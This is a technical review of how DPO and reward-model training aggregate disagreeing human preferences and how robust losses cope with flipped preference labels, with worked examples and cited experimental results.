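Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved that standard reward-model training ranks responses by a voting rule called the Borda count. A response's Borda count is the probability that a random person prefers it to a random alternative:

$$B(y)=\mathbb{E}_{y'\sim\mathcal D}\,\mathbb{E}_u\big[\sigma(r_u(y)-r_u(y'))\big]$$

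Here $r_u$ is the reward function of person $u$, and $\mathcal D$ is the distribution of responses in the preference data. Shirali and colleagues adapted the result to DPO. As Kim and colleagues showed, DPO raises a response's implicit reward when its actual win rate is above the one that the policy implies. Training therefore reaches its solution when the two are equal:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y'\sim\mathcal D}\big[\sigma(\hat r(y)-\hat r(y'))\big]=B(y)$$

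The left-hand side rises with $\hat r(y)$, so responses with higher Borda counts get higher implicit rewards. This assumes unlimited data and a policy flexible enough to match every win rate.

If everyone has the same rewards, the Borda count ranks responses correctly. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that it also matches the ranking by average reward if people's deviations from the average are independent across responses and have the same distribution for each, under a mild further condition. The ranking can go wrong when some responses are more divisive than others. Shirali and colleagues give an example with three equally common types of reader:

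| Summary | Type 1 | Type 2 | Type 3 | Average reward | Comparisons won |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 0 | 4 | 0 | 1.33 | 49.8% |
| Medium | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.00 | 50.3% |
| Long | 4 | 0 | 0 | 1.33 | 49.8% |

The medium summary has the lowest average reward, and no type of reader strongly favours it, but DPO ranks it first. A reader votes for their favourite of two summaries 95% of the time when the reward gap is 3 and 73% of the time when it is 1, so DPO gives the stronger preference too little extra weight.

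Shirali and colleagues call this "mediocrity promotion", but the effect in their example is very small. With β equal to 1 and a reference policy that writes each length equally often, DPO would produce medium summaries 33.6% of the time, compared with 26% for the best policy for average reward. DPO falls short here mainly because it barely changes the reference policy.

The Borda count also depends on which alternatives the developer sampled. Suppose half the population gives three responses rewards of 6, 1 and 4, and the other half gives them 3, 9 and 4. The second response has the highest average reward. If the third makes up 2% of the sampled responses and the other two are equally common, DPO ranks the second response highest. If the third makes up 4%, DPO ranks the first response highest, and more data will not correct this. This small change matters only because the vote between the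 first two is nearly tied, at 49.8% to 50.2%.

Shirali and colleagues analysed 1,519 questions from Pew Research Center surveys to see how often sampling matters. They treated political affiliation as the type and the answer options as responses. Changing the sampling distribution could alter the Borda ranking for 306 questions (20%) and the top option for 136 (9%). In half the affected cases, moving less than 23% of the probability between options was enough. The Borda count and average reward gave the same ranking on most questions. The analysis assumes that everyone with the same affiliation has the same rewards, so it may understate the problem.

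### Variance as the correction to DPO

A Taylor expansion shows how disagreement changes the vote. Let $\Delta_u$ be person $u$'s reward gap for a pair, $\bar\Delta$ the mean gap, and $V$ the variance of the gap across people. (Reward variance, by contrast, is measured across responses.) For each person,

$$\sigma(\Delta_u)\approx\sigma(\bar\Delta)+\sigma'(\bar\Delta)(\Delta_u-\bar\Delta)+\tfrac12\sigma''(\bar\Delta)(\Delta_u-\bar\Delta)^2$$

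Averaging over people removes the middle term, because deviations from the mean cancel:

$$P(y_1\succ y_2)\approx\sigma(\bar\Delta)+\tfrac12\,\sigma''(\bar\Delta)\,V$$

The second derivative is $\sigma''(z)=\sigma(z)(1-\sigma(z))(1-2\sigma(z))$, which is negative when $z$ is positive. Disagreement therefore pulls the vote towards an even split. Ordinary DPO leaves out the variance term, so it fits a small reward gap to a vote that is close because of disagreement.

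The approximation is accurate when people disagree moderately. For two equal groups with gaps of 2 and 1, it gives a vote share of 0.806, which is correct to three decimal places. For gaps of 4 and −1, $V$ is 6.25 and the formula gives 0.52, which is too low but closer to the true 0.625 than the 0.82 from the mean gap alone.

Shirali and colleagues include this term in DPO, replacing $\bar\Delta$ with the policy's implicit reward gap. In the second example, where the true mean gap is 1.5, their method would infer 1.98 if given the true variance, while ordinary DPO would infer 0.51. They tested the correction in a small artificial environment with 40 prompts, 40 responses and three types of user. DPO favoured a compromise between the types, while the corrected version favoured the responses with the highest average reward. Making the correction stronger than its theoretical value improved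 the policy further.

### Why anonymous labels hide the variance

If every label comes from a different, unidentified person, the data show only the vote share for each pair. A share of 62.5% could come from the two groups with gaps of +4 and −1, where the variance is 6.25, or from a population in which everyone has a gap of 0.51, where the variance is 0. Shirali and colleagues prove that no M-estimator can recover the variance from such data. An M-estimator is any method that minimises an average loss over the data, which includes most practical machine learning. Its expected loss depends only on the vote shares, so it must give the same answer for both populations.

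Anonymous labels can't reliably reveal the ranking by average reward either. If everyone prefers A to B by 1, A gets 73% of the votes. If one person in 100 prefers A by 100 and the rest are indifferent, the average gap is still 1, but A gets only 50.5%. With one person in 10,000 and a gap of 10,000, A's share is 50.005%. No fixed amount of data is enough to detect every such preference. Siththaranjan and colleagues had proved a similar result for people who always choose the response they prefer.

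Two labels from the same person provide the missing information. In the population with gaps of +4 and −1, someone who compares A and B twice gives the same answer 79% of the time, while two different people agree only 53% of the time. If everyone had a gap of 0.51, both figures would be 53%. Let $J_1$ be the probability that one person chooses A both times, and $J_2$ the probability that they choose A and then B. The variance is approximately

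$$V\approx\frac{J_1-(J_1+J_2)^2}{\sigma'(\bar\Delta)^2}$$

The numerator is the part of label variance that comes from differences between people. In the example it is 0.127, and the formula gives a $V$ of 5.7, a little below the true 6.25.

Shirali and colleagues train a model on two different comparisons by the same person, then use it to predict how someone would answer the same comparison twice. Annotator IDs are therefore enough, and nobody has to answer the same question twice, provided the model generalises well to repeated questions.

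Rankings and response times can also help. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) reports that identifying annotator types requires rankings of at least three responses, which link several comparisons by the same person. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2026) uses the time each annotator takes to choose, with a psychological model in which people choose faster when the reward gap is larger.

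An assumption about the population can replace extra data. In *The Sign Estimator*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2025) assume that people's rewards are spread symmetrically around the average, so the majority prefers the response with the higher average reward in every pair. Their method trains the reward model to agree with as many votes as possible, instead of fitting the vote shares. On preferences from simulated people modelled on real users, the method cut disagreement with the population's average preferences from 12% to 8%.

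The assumption fails when a small minority feels much more strongly than everyone else. In another of Shirali and colleagues' examples, 90% of people prefer a response by 0.5, while the other 10% find it offensive and disfavour it by 10.5. The response gets 56% of the votes, but the average preference for it is −0.6. Both the sign estimator and DPO would choose the offensive response.

### Learning only from unanimous pairs

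If someone from every type labels each pair, DPO can learn the average reward exactly. The method relies on the fact that $\sigma(z)/\sigma(-z)=e^z$. With $n$ equally common types, the probability that all of them prefer A, divided by the probability that all prefer B, is

$$\prod_u\frac{\sigma(\Delta_u)}{\sigma(-\Delta_u)}=e^{\sum_u\Delta_u}=e^{\,n\bar\Delta}$$

Among unanimous votes, A therefore wins with probability $\sigma(n\bar\Delta)$. Shirali and colleagues train only on unanimous pairs and multiply the implicit reward gap in the DPO loss by $n$. For example, if two types have reward gaps of 4 and −1, both choose A 26.4% of the time and both choose B 1.3% of the time. The ratio is 20.1, or $e^3$, and halving the exponent gives the correct mean gap of 1.5.

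The method discards the other 72% of votes in this example. It would be better to use them, but Shirali and colleagues prove that with more than three types, no loss can do so and still be correct for every population if it depends on the responses only through their probabilities under the policy and the reference policy. To be correct for every population, such a loss must have an expected gradient of zero when the implicit gap equals the mean gap. The mean gap fixes the ratio between the probabilities of the two unanimous outcomes, but the probabilities of different split votes also depend on the individual gaps. Any gradient from split votes would therefore move the policy away from the right answer in some populations. The share of votes discarded rises quickly with the number of types. If ten types are all indifferent between two responses, they will be unanimous in one of every 512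 votes on average.

Filtering an ordinary dataset for unanimous pairs doesn't have the same effect, because the annotators are a random sample instead of one from each type. In the example, two random people both choose A with probability 0.625² and both choose B with probability 0.375², so the inferred gap is 2 × 0.51, and halving it gives 0.51 again.

Shirali and colleagues tested the method on Llama-3-8B, using prompts and responses from Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless (HH) dataset and three simulated types of annotator, who preferred long, short or medium-length text. With DPO, the policy's implicit rewards agreed with the average reward on 67.4% of test pairs when the labels came from random types, and on 71.7% with the new loss. For reward models, agreement rose from 89.6% to 93.9%. The experiment does not measure the harm from discarding data, because the researchers redrew the three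 votes on each pair until they were unanimous.

A more practical alternative is to train a reward model for each type, average their scores and use the averages to relabel the pairs for DPO. This uses all the data, but the developer must know the types and train several models.

### How much average utility training can lose

The impossibility results do not show how bad the outcome can be. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure this by distortion, the worst-case ratio of the best achievable average utility to the average utility that a method achieves. They assume that each person's utilities lie between 0 and 1 and that a difference of $d$ in utility produces a reward gap of $bd$. A higher $b$ means more consistent choices.

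Their lower bound comes from populations that look indifferent. Take $b=5$, and suppose that 20% of people give one response a utility of 1 and all others 0, while 80% give that response 0 and all others 0.1. The vote on every pair is then almost exactly even, because the minority's strong preference balances the majority's weak one. The special response has an average utility of 0.20 and the others have 0.08, but a method with one label per person cannot tell which response is special. More generally, no method can guarantee a distortion below

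$$\frac b2\cdot\frac{1+e^{-b}}{1-e^{-b}}$$

which is 2.53 for $b=5$.

Nash learning from human feedback achieves this bound. It treats training as a game between two policies and looks for one that no rival allowed by the KL limit can beat in more than half of comparisons. For large $b$, the distortion of RLHF and DPO is at least about $b$, which is twice the optimum. Their distortion is at most the square of the optimum without a KL limit, but can grow exponentially in $b$ with one.

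In the proof of the exponential result, most comparisons involve a response that the reference policy almost never writes, so the reward model is inaccurate for the responses that matter. The result is less worrying in practice because developers usually try to collect comparisons on their own model's responses. Gölz and colleagues leave open how bad RLHF can be in that case.

Losses in real populations may also be much smaller than in the worst case. In *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026) simulated one comparison per person from human ratings of four coffees. Nash learning had an average distortion of 1.28 in the group that fared worst. Their method, which can give different groups different responses, reduced this to 1.08. It requires knowing which groups each user belongs to, but the groups can overlap.

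### Other possible targets

A policy that chooses different responses for different users avoids part of the problem. Suppose half of users get a utility of 1 from the first of two responses and 0 from the second, while the other half get the reverse. Any policy that ignores who is asking then averages 0.5, while a personalised one can reach 1. But developers may want a single policy for all users on matters of fact or safety, and then they still have to decide how to combine people's preferences.

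Siththaranjan and colleagues give an example that favours average reward. Most users of a college-admissions chatbot have high incomes and slightly prefer not to see information about grants for poorer students. The Borda count favours leaving this information out, although it matters greatly to the minority who need it. But they also warn that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous. In the Bradley-Terry model, someone who always prefers one response to another has an infinite reward gap, so a single such annotator could outweigh everyone else. The Borda count limits each person's influence, though people can still benefit from misreporting their preferences.

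A developer might instead want to protect the worst-off users by maximising the lowest reward. The argument against this applies only because comparisons don't reveal each person's zero point. Ratings on a shared scale could provide one if people use the scale in the same way. Majority rule is another option. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) cites a reweighted Bradley-Terry loss that respects unanimous preferences and follows the majority on each pair when those majorities form a consistent ranking. The majorities may not form one, since they can prefer A to B, B to C and C to A.

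Shirali and colleagues accept that the choice is social and political. Average reward seems a reasonable default for differences in taste, where nobody is badly harmed. It is harder to defend for safety, where a slight convenience to many people could outweigh a serious harm to a few.

### Error from finite data

The problems so far remain with unlimited data. With finite data, the estimated parameters also vary from one sample of pairs to another. Ye, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback for Large Language Models Fine-Tuning*, reduce this error with a method called variance-reduced preference optimisation (VRPO). They first train an auxiliary model to predict preferences. It can be larger than the main model, or need not assign each response a single reward. The main model then minimises

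$$\mathcal L(\text{pairs, human labels})-\mathcal L(\text{same pairs, auxiliary labels})+\mathcal L(\text{new pairs, auxiliary labels})$$

The auxiliary labels are probabilities, and the new pairs come from the reference policy. If the original responses also came from that policy, the last two terms cancel on average, so they leave the target unchanged but still correct for an unrepresentative sample. Suppose the longer response wins in 70% of the labelled pairs, and the auxiliary model predicts 69% for those pairs but 64% for a large set of new ones. The sample probably contains too many pairs where the longer response is better, and the corrected estimate is 65%.

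VRPO therefore reduces the error that comes from which responses were sampled, but not the error from randomness in the human labels. This explains why Ye and colleagues find no gain for large samples when the main model is correctly specified. In that case, the expected gradient at the true parameters is zero for every pair, so it doesn't matter which pairs were sampled. If people disagree and a single Bradley-Terry model can't fit their votes, the expected gradients point in different directions for different pairs, and VRPO reduces the resulting noise. The theorem also requires the auxiliary model to become accurate as the amount of data grows. Even then, VRPO estimates the same target more precisely, so with the usual loss it would still rank responses by Borda count.

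In experiments on the HH dataset, a GPT judge preferred VRPO's responses to those of nine other methods in 53 to 98% of comparisons. It preferred them to DPO's in 78 to 81%, depending on the sampling temperature. The hinge loss that VRPO used in place of DPO's usual loss doesn't explain the gain, because DPO did worse with a hinge loss than without one. On AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark of general instructions, VRPO beat the fine-tuned starting model 93.8% of the time, compared with 84.1% for DPO and 90.9% for the best alternative. The gains were smaller on a summarisation dataset where only an approximate reference policy was available, as the theory would predict.

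Lower variance may not be the only reason for these large improvements. Unlike the nine other methods, VRPO also trains on new responses with labels from a more flexible preference model. A comparison with DPO trained directly on the auxiliary model's labels would help separate the two effects.

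## Experiments that flip preference labels

In flip experiments, researchers reverse a known share of the labels in a dataset of preference pairs and leave everything else unchanged. They then train a policy on the altered data and compare it with one trained on the original labels.

DPO tolerates a moderate share of randomly flipped labels but fails quickly as the share grows further. Several changes to its loss make it more tolerant, although the benefit varies a lot between studies. It is much less clear whether these changes help when people really disagree.

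### The damage at different flip rates

Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024), in *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, used DPO to train a small policy (770 million parameters) on two tasks, summarising Reddit posts and replying helpfully in a dialogue. A larger model with 11 billion parameters played the part of the true reward. Its scores decided the correct label for each pair of responses, so the researchers knew exactly which labels were wrong. They tested three kinds of error:

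- Random errors reverse every label with the same probability.
- Stochastic errors follow the Bradley-Terry model, with the reward gap divided by a constant. They are most common on pairs with a small gap.
- Gaussian errors come from adding random noise to each response's reward before comparing the two, as an inaccurate reward model would. These are also most common on close pairs.

Gao and colleagues then measured the win rate, which is how often the trained policy's response had a higher true reward than the starting model's. Below a flip rate of 30%, each extra 10 percentage points of flips lowered the win rate by less than 10 points. Above 40%, the same increase lowered it by 20 to 30 points. At 45%, the policy still beat the starting model more than half the time, and at 50%, where the labels carry no information, it did slightly worse. All three kinds of error did about the same harm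 at the same flip rate. Neither a larger β nor more dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, helped. Discarding pairs with small reward gaps helped against stochastic and Gaussian errors but not against random ones.

In *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?* (2025), Im and Li analyse theoretically how well training on noisy labels generalises to new examples. A simple calculation can explain why performance falls faster as the flip rate rises. Suppose that 25 pairs in a dataset all reflect the same preference, such as for a clear explanation over a technical one, and that the policy learns whatever most of their labels favour. If labels are flipped at random, the errors cancel out until they are nearly as common as correct labels. The chance that most of the 25 labels are right is over 99.9% at a flip rate of 20%, 98% at 30%,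 85% at 40% and 69% at 45%.

The same effect appears in the gradient. If a share $p$ of annotators prefers the first response and a share $\epsilon$ of labels is then reversed at random, the share of labels for the first response becomes $q$, where

$$q-\tfrac12=(1-2\epsilon)\left(p-\tfrac12\right)$$

At the start of DPO training, the average gradient from a pair is proportional to $q-\tfrac12$, so randomly flipping 40% of the labels reduces it to a fifth and the labels' PVar to a twenty-fifth. Random flips therefore make every prompt resemble one with low PVar.

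### Why DPO fits wrong labels so closely

As with a reward model, a single label per pair sets no limit on the reward gap that DPO aims for. If a share $q$ of the labels on a pair favours one response, the loss is smallest at an implicit reward gap of

$$u^*=\log\frac{q}{1-q}$$

as Qu, Li and Yuan (2026), in *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization Under Noisy Preference Labels*, derive. With one label per pair, $q$ is always 1 and the best gap is infinite. β doesn't prevent this, because it only determines how far the policy must move to produce a given gap.

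In practice, the gap stays finite but can grow much larger than human agreement justifies. Devanathan, Nathan and Kumar (2024), in *The Paradox of Preference*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model on human preferences, and its DPO loss fell to 0.031. If every pair had the same loss, the policy would assign each label a probability of 97%. Annotators usually agree on 60 to 70% of pairs.

Azar and colleagues proposed identity preference optimisation (IPO) in 2023 to limit this overfitting. *PORT* (Zhu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) gives its loss as $(u-\tfrac12)^2$, where $u$ is the implicit reward of the labelled winner minus that of the loser. If a share $q$ of people prefer A to B, the reward gap between A and B that minimises the expected loss is $q-\tfrac12$, which can't exceed one half. For the sky prompt, where 88% prefer A, it is 0.38.

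The limit on the gap has not made IPO reliably better than DPO. In Devanathan and colleagues' tests on unaltered human labels, IPO scored 5.48 out of 10 on MT-Bench with the default β, while DPO scored 6.72. After the researchers tuned β for each method, IPO scored 7.11 and DPO 7.18, so a well-chosen β evidently mattered more than the choice of loss.

### Three corrections to the loss

Conservative DPO (cDPO), from a 2023 note by Eric Mitchell, uses label smoothing. It treats each label as having a probability $\epsilon$ of being wrong:

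$$\mathcal L_{\mathrm{cDPO}}=-(1-\epsilon)\log\sigma(u)-\epsilon\log\sigma(-u)$$

This loss is smallest at a gap of $\log\frac{1-\epsilon}{\epsilon}$, which is 1.39 for a flip rate of 20% and 0.41 for 40%. Making the policy more confident than this does not reduce the loss further.

The drawback is that smoothing may shrink a gap that flips have already shrunk. If the policy learns from many similar pairs and can't memorise each one, ordinary DPO also stops at a gap of $\log\frac{1-\epsilon}{\epsilon}$, because a share $1-\epsilon$ of the labels is right. With 20% flips, matching smoothing lowers the correct response's effective share from 0.8 to 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68, and the gap is 0.75. With 40% flips, the share is 0.52 and the gap is only 0.08, so the policy barely moves from the reference policy.

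Robust DPO (rDPO), which Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan proposed in 2024, corrects the bias instead. It subtracts the loss for the reversed label:

$$\mathcal L_{\mathrm{rDPO}}=\frac{-(1-\epsilon)\log\sigma(u)+\epsilon\log\sigma(-u)}{1-2\epsilon}$$

If a share $\epsilon$ of labels is reversed at random, the average of the rDPO loss is exactly the DPO loss on the correct labels. The correction scales the loss by $1/(1-2\epsilon)$, which is 1.7 at a flip rate of 20% and 5 at 40%. At the start of training with a 40% flip rate, the gradient from each label is five times as large as in DPO, and its variance is 25 times as large. The average gradient is also five times as large, so rDPO starts with the same signal-to-noise ratio as DPO. It removes a bias without adding information. It also encourages memorisation more than DPO does, because its loss on a single pair falls towards minus infinity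 as the gap grows, whereas DPO's loss never falls below zero.

Dr. DPO, from Wu, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models*, doesn't need an estimate of the flip rate. Its loss is

$$\mathcal L_{\mathrm{Dr.\,DPO}}=-\beta'\log\mathbb E\big[\sigma(u)^{1/\beta'}\big]$$

where $\beta'$ is a constant with a default value of 1. At that value, Dr. DPO maximises the average probability that the policy gives to the labels, while DPO maximises the average of the log probability. A label that the policy finds extremely unlikely can make the log probability arbitrarily bad, but it can lower the average probability only slightly.

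To see how the methods treat suspicious labels, compare the weights they give to a pair's gradient. Xu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *When Human Preferences Flip*, show that cDPO subtracts $\epsilon$ from DPO's weight and rDPO adds $\epsilon/(1-2\epsilon)$. With a flip rate of 20%, the weights are:

| Loss | Policy contradicts the label ($u=-2$) | Policy is neutral ($u=0$) | Policy agrees with the label ($u=2$) |
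|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.88 | 0.50 | 0.12 |
| cDPO | 0.68 | 0.30 | −0.08 |
| rDPO | 1.21 | 0.83 | 0.45 |
| Dr. DPO, before dividing by the batch average | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.10 |

DPO gives labels that the policy contradicts seven times as much weight as labels it agrees with. Dr. DPO weights them equally. Its formula picks the reweighting of the data under which the policy looks best, although Wu and colleagues describe this as optimising for the worst case. A true worst-case method would give flipped labels even more weight than DPO does. The risk with Dr. DPO is that it also neglects correct labels that the policy has not yet learned.

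### How well the corrections work

Wu and colleagues trained a model with 2.8 billion parameters on the HH dataset after flipping up to 40% of the labels. They measured accuracy, the share of unaltered test pairs that the implicit rewards ranked as labelled, and how often GPT-4 preferred the policy's response to the chosen response in the dataset:

| Method | Accuracy, no flips | Accuracy, 40% flips | Win rate, no flips | Win rate, 40% flips |
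|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 63.6% | 55.2% | 54.4% | 49.0% |
| cDPO | 63.5% | 55.3% | 51.5% | 45.7% |
| rDPO | 64.4% | 57.1% | 52.2% | 53.5% |
| Dr. DPO | 66.2% | 58.8% | 56.7% | 61.7% |

Dr. DPO's win rate is five points higher with 40% of the labels flipped than with none. Random label errors shouldn't improve a policy, so the win rates may be unreliable. The accuracy results are more plausible. Dr. DPO leads DPO by 2.6 points without flips and 3.6 points with 40% flips, so most of its advantage doesn't depend on the added errors. Wu and colleagues attribute the lead without flips to errors already in HH. They may be right, but a loss that gives less weight to hard pairs could also help for other reasons.

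Devanathan and colleagues found that cDPO did worse than DPO at every flip rate they tested, from 5% to 75%. With 25% of human labels flipped, cDPO scored 6.28 on MT-Bench and DPO scored 6.73. Tuning β at a flip rate of 5% improved both methods but left DPO ahead. However, flipping labels barely changed DPO's score. With labels from GPT-4 Turbo, DPO scored 6.99 on the original data and 6.98 with 75% of the labels flipped, compared with 6.75 for the starting model. A policy trained on mostly flipped labels should get worse, so the scores seem to reflect something other than the content of the labels. The results show that cDPO can do harm, but they aren't good evidence that DPO is unaffected by flips.

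Qu and colleagues provide a more informative comparison. They trained Llama-2-7B on Reddit summaries (TL;DR) and on HH with random flips, and asked GPT-5.1 to compare each method's responses with those of DPO trained on the same labels. The score is 1 plus the share of wins minus the share of losses, so anything above 1 is better than DPO:

| Method | TL;DR, 20% | TL;DR, 30% | TL;DR, 40% | HH, 20% | HH, 30% | HH, 40% |
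|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| cDPO | 0.78 | 0.76 | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.91 |
| IPO | 0.59 | 0.72 | 0.87 | 0.66 | 0.77 | 0.89 |
| rDPO | 1.33 | 1.41 | 1.41 | 1.25 | 1.33 | 1.22 |
| Dr. DPO | 1.44 | 1.52 | 1.37 | 1.40 | 1.44 | 1.24 |
| PACMR-DPO | 1.48 | 1.53 | 1.50 | 1.45 | 1.61 | 1.24 |

cDPO and IPO, which limit the gap, lose to DPO throughout. They come closest at 40% flips, which is what one would expect if they keep the policy near its starting point while DPO itself deteriorates. Other studies are kinder to cDPO. In Zhu and colleagues' test with 30% flips, a GPT judge gave it a win rate of 60.5%, compared with 56.8% for DPO. The results probably depend on how each study set β and the amount of smoothing.

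### Learning which labels to trust

PACMR-DPO, Qu and colleagues' method, replaces the fixed weights of Dr. DPO with learned ones. A small network takes the difference and the sum of a pair's implicit rewards and outputs a weight between 0 and 1. Training the network would normally require some labels known to be correct. Qu and colleagues instead translate prompts into Chinese and back, and adjust the network so that the policy prefers the same response for both versions of the prompt. They expect real preferences to persist better than memorised errors when the wording changes.

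On TL;DR with 20% flips, the network gave correct labels an average weight of 0.72 and flipped labels 0.33. On HH with 40% flips, the averages were 0.52 and 0.50, so the network barely distinguished them. PACMR-DPO still beat DPO there by about the same margin as rDPO and Dr. DPO did, so its gain can't have come mainly from detecting flips. A fixed weight of $\sigma(u)$ did nearly as well as the learned weights in three of the six settings. Learning the weights helped most clearly on TL;DR with 40% flips (1.50 compared with 1.37) and on HH with 30% (1.61 compared with 1.49).

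Cho, Ahn and Yun (2026), in *PLC-DPO*, correct suspicious labels instead of only reducing their weight. Their method subtracts a running average from a pair's implicit reward gap and divides by a running standard deviation. A high result is evidence for the original label, a low one for the reversed label, and one near zero for a tie. The method turns this evidence into three weights that add up to one, and mixes three losses:

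$$q_{\mathrm{clean}}\big[-\log\sigma(u)\big]+q_{\mathrm{flip}}\big[-\log\sigma(-u)\big]+q_{\mathrm{tie}}\log\big(1+e^{|u|}\big)$$

The last term is smallest when the gap is zero. Training begins with ordinary DPO because the gaps carry little information until the policy has learned something. Only pairs with one clearly dominant weight receive much correction.

In Cho and colleagues' best-known test, on the 80 Vicuna questions, PLC-DPO trained with 30% of labels flipped beat a DPO model trained on clean labels 61.9% of the time. But in a separate test on the same questions, its win rate varied between training runs with a standard deviation of 7 points. Their results on two larger datasets, Nectar and ORPO-mix, are more convincing. With the original labels, PLC-DPO was about level with DPO trained on the same data, with win rates of 50.0% and 50.9% respectively. With 30% of labels flipped,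 its win rates rose to 72.3% and 69.5%, as expected of a method meant to handle wrong labels.

The method does so without identifying individual flipped labels very accurately. In a run with 20% flips, the average flip weight was 0.47 on flipped pairs and 0.20 on the others. Since the others were four times as numerous, they received over 60% of the total flip weight. Some of them may already have been mislabelled before the flips were added. But the method also compares each gap with the average, so a correctly labelled pair with a smaller gap than usual can look like a flip.

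Cho and colleagues also applied a trained model to pairs from MultiPref. The average tie weight was 0.081 on pairs where annotators were unanimous, 0.090 where they diverged and 0.100 where most called a tie. The averages are in the expected order, but the differences are too small to identify contested pairs. They did not train on MultiPref, so the check doesn't show that the method produces a better policy when people disagree. In their ablations, removing the tie option lowered the average win rate by 1.4 points, while removing the option to reverse labels lowered it by 7.4.

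PORT, the method of Zhu and colleagues, assigns weights to tokens instead of whole pairs, because a rejected response can contain good passages and a chosen one can contain mistakes. It ranks the probabilities of all the tokens in a batch from 0 to 1, then compares the rank of the winner's token at each position, $F_{w,t}$, with the rank of the loser's token at the same position, $F_{l,t}$:

$$w_t=\gamma\,e^{-\rho\,(F_{l,t}-F_{w,t})}$$

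PORT gives a position less weight if the policy assigns a much higher probability to the loser's token than to the winner's. With 30% of labels flipped on AlpacaFarm, a set of general instructions, Llama-2-7B's win rate was 67.6% with PORT, 64.8% with the best alternative and 56.8% with DPO. On Qwen3-4B, PORT and that alternative performed almost the same. When Zhu and colleagues trained on HH and raised the flip rate from 20% to 40%, the share of safe responses fell from 56% to 53% with PORT and from 45% to 38% with DPO.

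These are good results, but the explanation is doubtful. The tenth token of one response may have nothing to do with the tenth token of the other. With the chosen settings, $\rho=0.3$ and $\gamma=1.5$, every weight lies between 1.1 and 2.0. Multiplying all the weights by 1.5 has the same effect as raising β by half, so isolating the effect of treating tokens differently would require a comparison with DPO at the higher β. When flips are random, Zhu and colleagues' guarantee that reweighting reduces bias also fails near the start of training, because giving a pair less weight then removes more correct signal than error.

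### Flips that follow a pattern

Random flips are forgiving because they cancel out across similar pairs. Xu and colleagues studied flips that depend on the pair, as they would if annotators made more mistakes on long texts. Their loss, FA-DPO, gives each pair $x$ its own flip probability $\epsilon_x$:

$$\mathcal L_{\mathrm{FA}}=-\log\big[(1-\epsilon_x)\,\sigma(u)+\epsilon_x\,(1-\sigma(u))\big]$$

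A logistic regression estimates $\epsilon_x$ from features of the two responses, such as their lengths, their probabilities under the policy and their implicit rewards. Training alternates between fitting this regression and updating the policy. If $\epsilon_x$ is one half, the pair has no effect, and if it is higher, the loss favours the reversed label.

Flipping labels in a pattern can badly degrade the trained model. On HH Golden, a version of HH with a much larger difference between chosen and rejected responses, flipping 10% of the labels cut a DPO-trained model's win rate against its starting model from 87% to 34%. Gao and colleagues saw a loss of less than 10 points at the same flip rate. The models and datasets differ, so the pattern may not explain the whole gap, but it is a plausible cause. If nearly all the flips fall on long pairs, most labels on those pairs can be wrong even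 when only 10% of all labels are.

FA-DPO's win rate was 89% with 10% of labels flipped and 79% with 40% flipped. On UltraFeedback, a dataset with AI-generated ratings, its accuracy was still 71% at 40% flips, while DPO's fell to 52%, about chance. Yet DPO's win rate at 40% flips was 64%, only three points lower than without flips. As in Devanathan and colleagues' experiment, a policy can do well with a judge after learning almost nothing about which response people prefer.

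The test was also unusually favourable to FA-DPO. Xu and colleagues generated the flips with a logistic model of the same form as their estimator, and reversed a label whenever the model's output exceeded 0.8. The estimator used only the length features, but its predictions had a correlation of 0.94 with the true flip probabilities. Real annotators' mistakes are unlikely to follow such a simple rule.

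Even with a perfect estimator, the labels alone would not determine how much of the disagreement comes from annotators' mistakes. Suppose that 62% of the labels on some kind of pair favour the longer response. Perhaps 62% of people prefer it and nobody makes mistakes, or perhaps 80% prefer it and annotators accidentally reverse 30% of their labels, since 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.62. FA-DPO can distinguish these cases only through its assumptions about which features cause mistakes and which ones people care about.

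### Errors and minority votes

In a flip experiment, the researcher knows which labels are wrong because they reversed them. A minority vote in a real dataset may be a mistake, but it may also be an accurate report of what one person prefers. Gao and colleagues cite estimates that 20 to 40% of preference labels are noisy, meaning that they differ from a reference such as an expert's choice. Results for the same percentage of random flips are therefore not a reliable estimate of the damage from this noise.

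Random flips also distort the data on pairs where most people agree, such as the sky prompt's A and B, while real disagreement is concentrated on pairs like B and C. People are evenly split between B and C, so reversing the label on that pair changes nothing on average. In the formula for random flips, a pair with $p=\tfrac12$ stays at one half whatever the flip rate.

Stochastic errors resemble disagreement more closely than random flips do because they are more common on close pairs. Zhu and colleagues compared the two, each at a rate of 40%. DPO produced safe responses 38% of the time with either kind, in line with Gao and colleagues' finding that the kind of error hardly matters. But the remedies were less effective against stochastic errors. PORT produced safe responses 53% of the time with random flips and 49% with stochastic errors, and Dr. DPO did so 48% and 44% of the time. These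 methods use the policy to identify suspicious labels, which is hardest when the two responses are almost equally good.

Flip rates are not comparable across studies because the starting labels differ. Gao and colleagues' original labels were correct by definition, while HH contains an unknown number of errors. If 20% of HH's labels were already wrong, flipping 40% of all labels at random would make 44% wrong, not 60%, because some flips would correct existing errors.

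Correcting labels could do harm when people disagree because of stable differences in taste. If 60% of people prefer concise answers and 40% prefer detailed ones, a method that treats the 40% as mistakes and reverses their labels would push the reward gap towards infinity, and the policy would almost stop writing detailed answers. Soft labels that record vote shares would preserve the minority's preference. A high score after random flips doesn't show whether a method would preserve or erase that preference, because the minority labels in those experiments are always errors.

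## Experiments that select data by preference variance

In selection experiments, researchers keep the labels unchanged, train on part of a dataset and test whether that part works better than another. Flip experiments instead change the labels and keep the prompts and responses the same. Policies trained on high-PVar prompts do slightly better than policies trained on random ones, and filtering pairs by reward gap has often produced larger gains. But the selected data also differ from the rest in other ways, and few of the experiments can show which difference matters.

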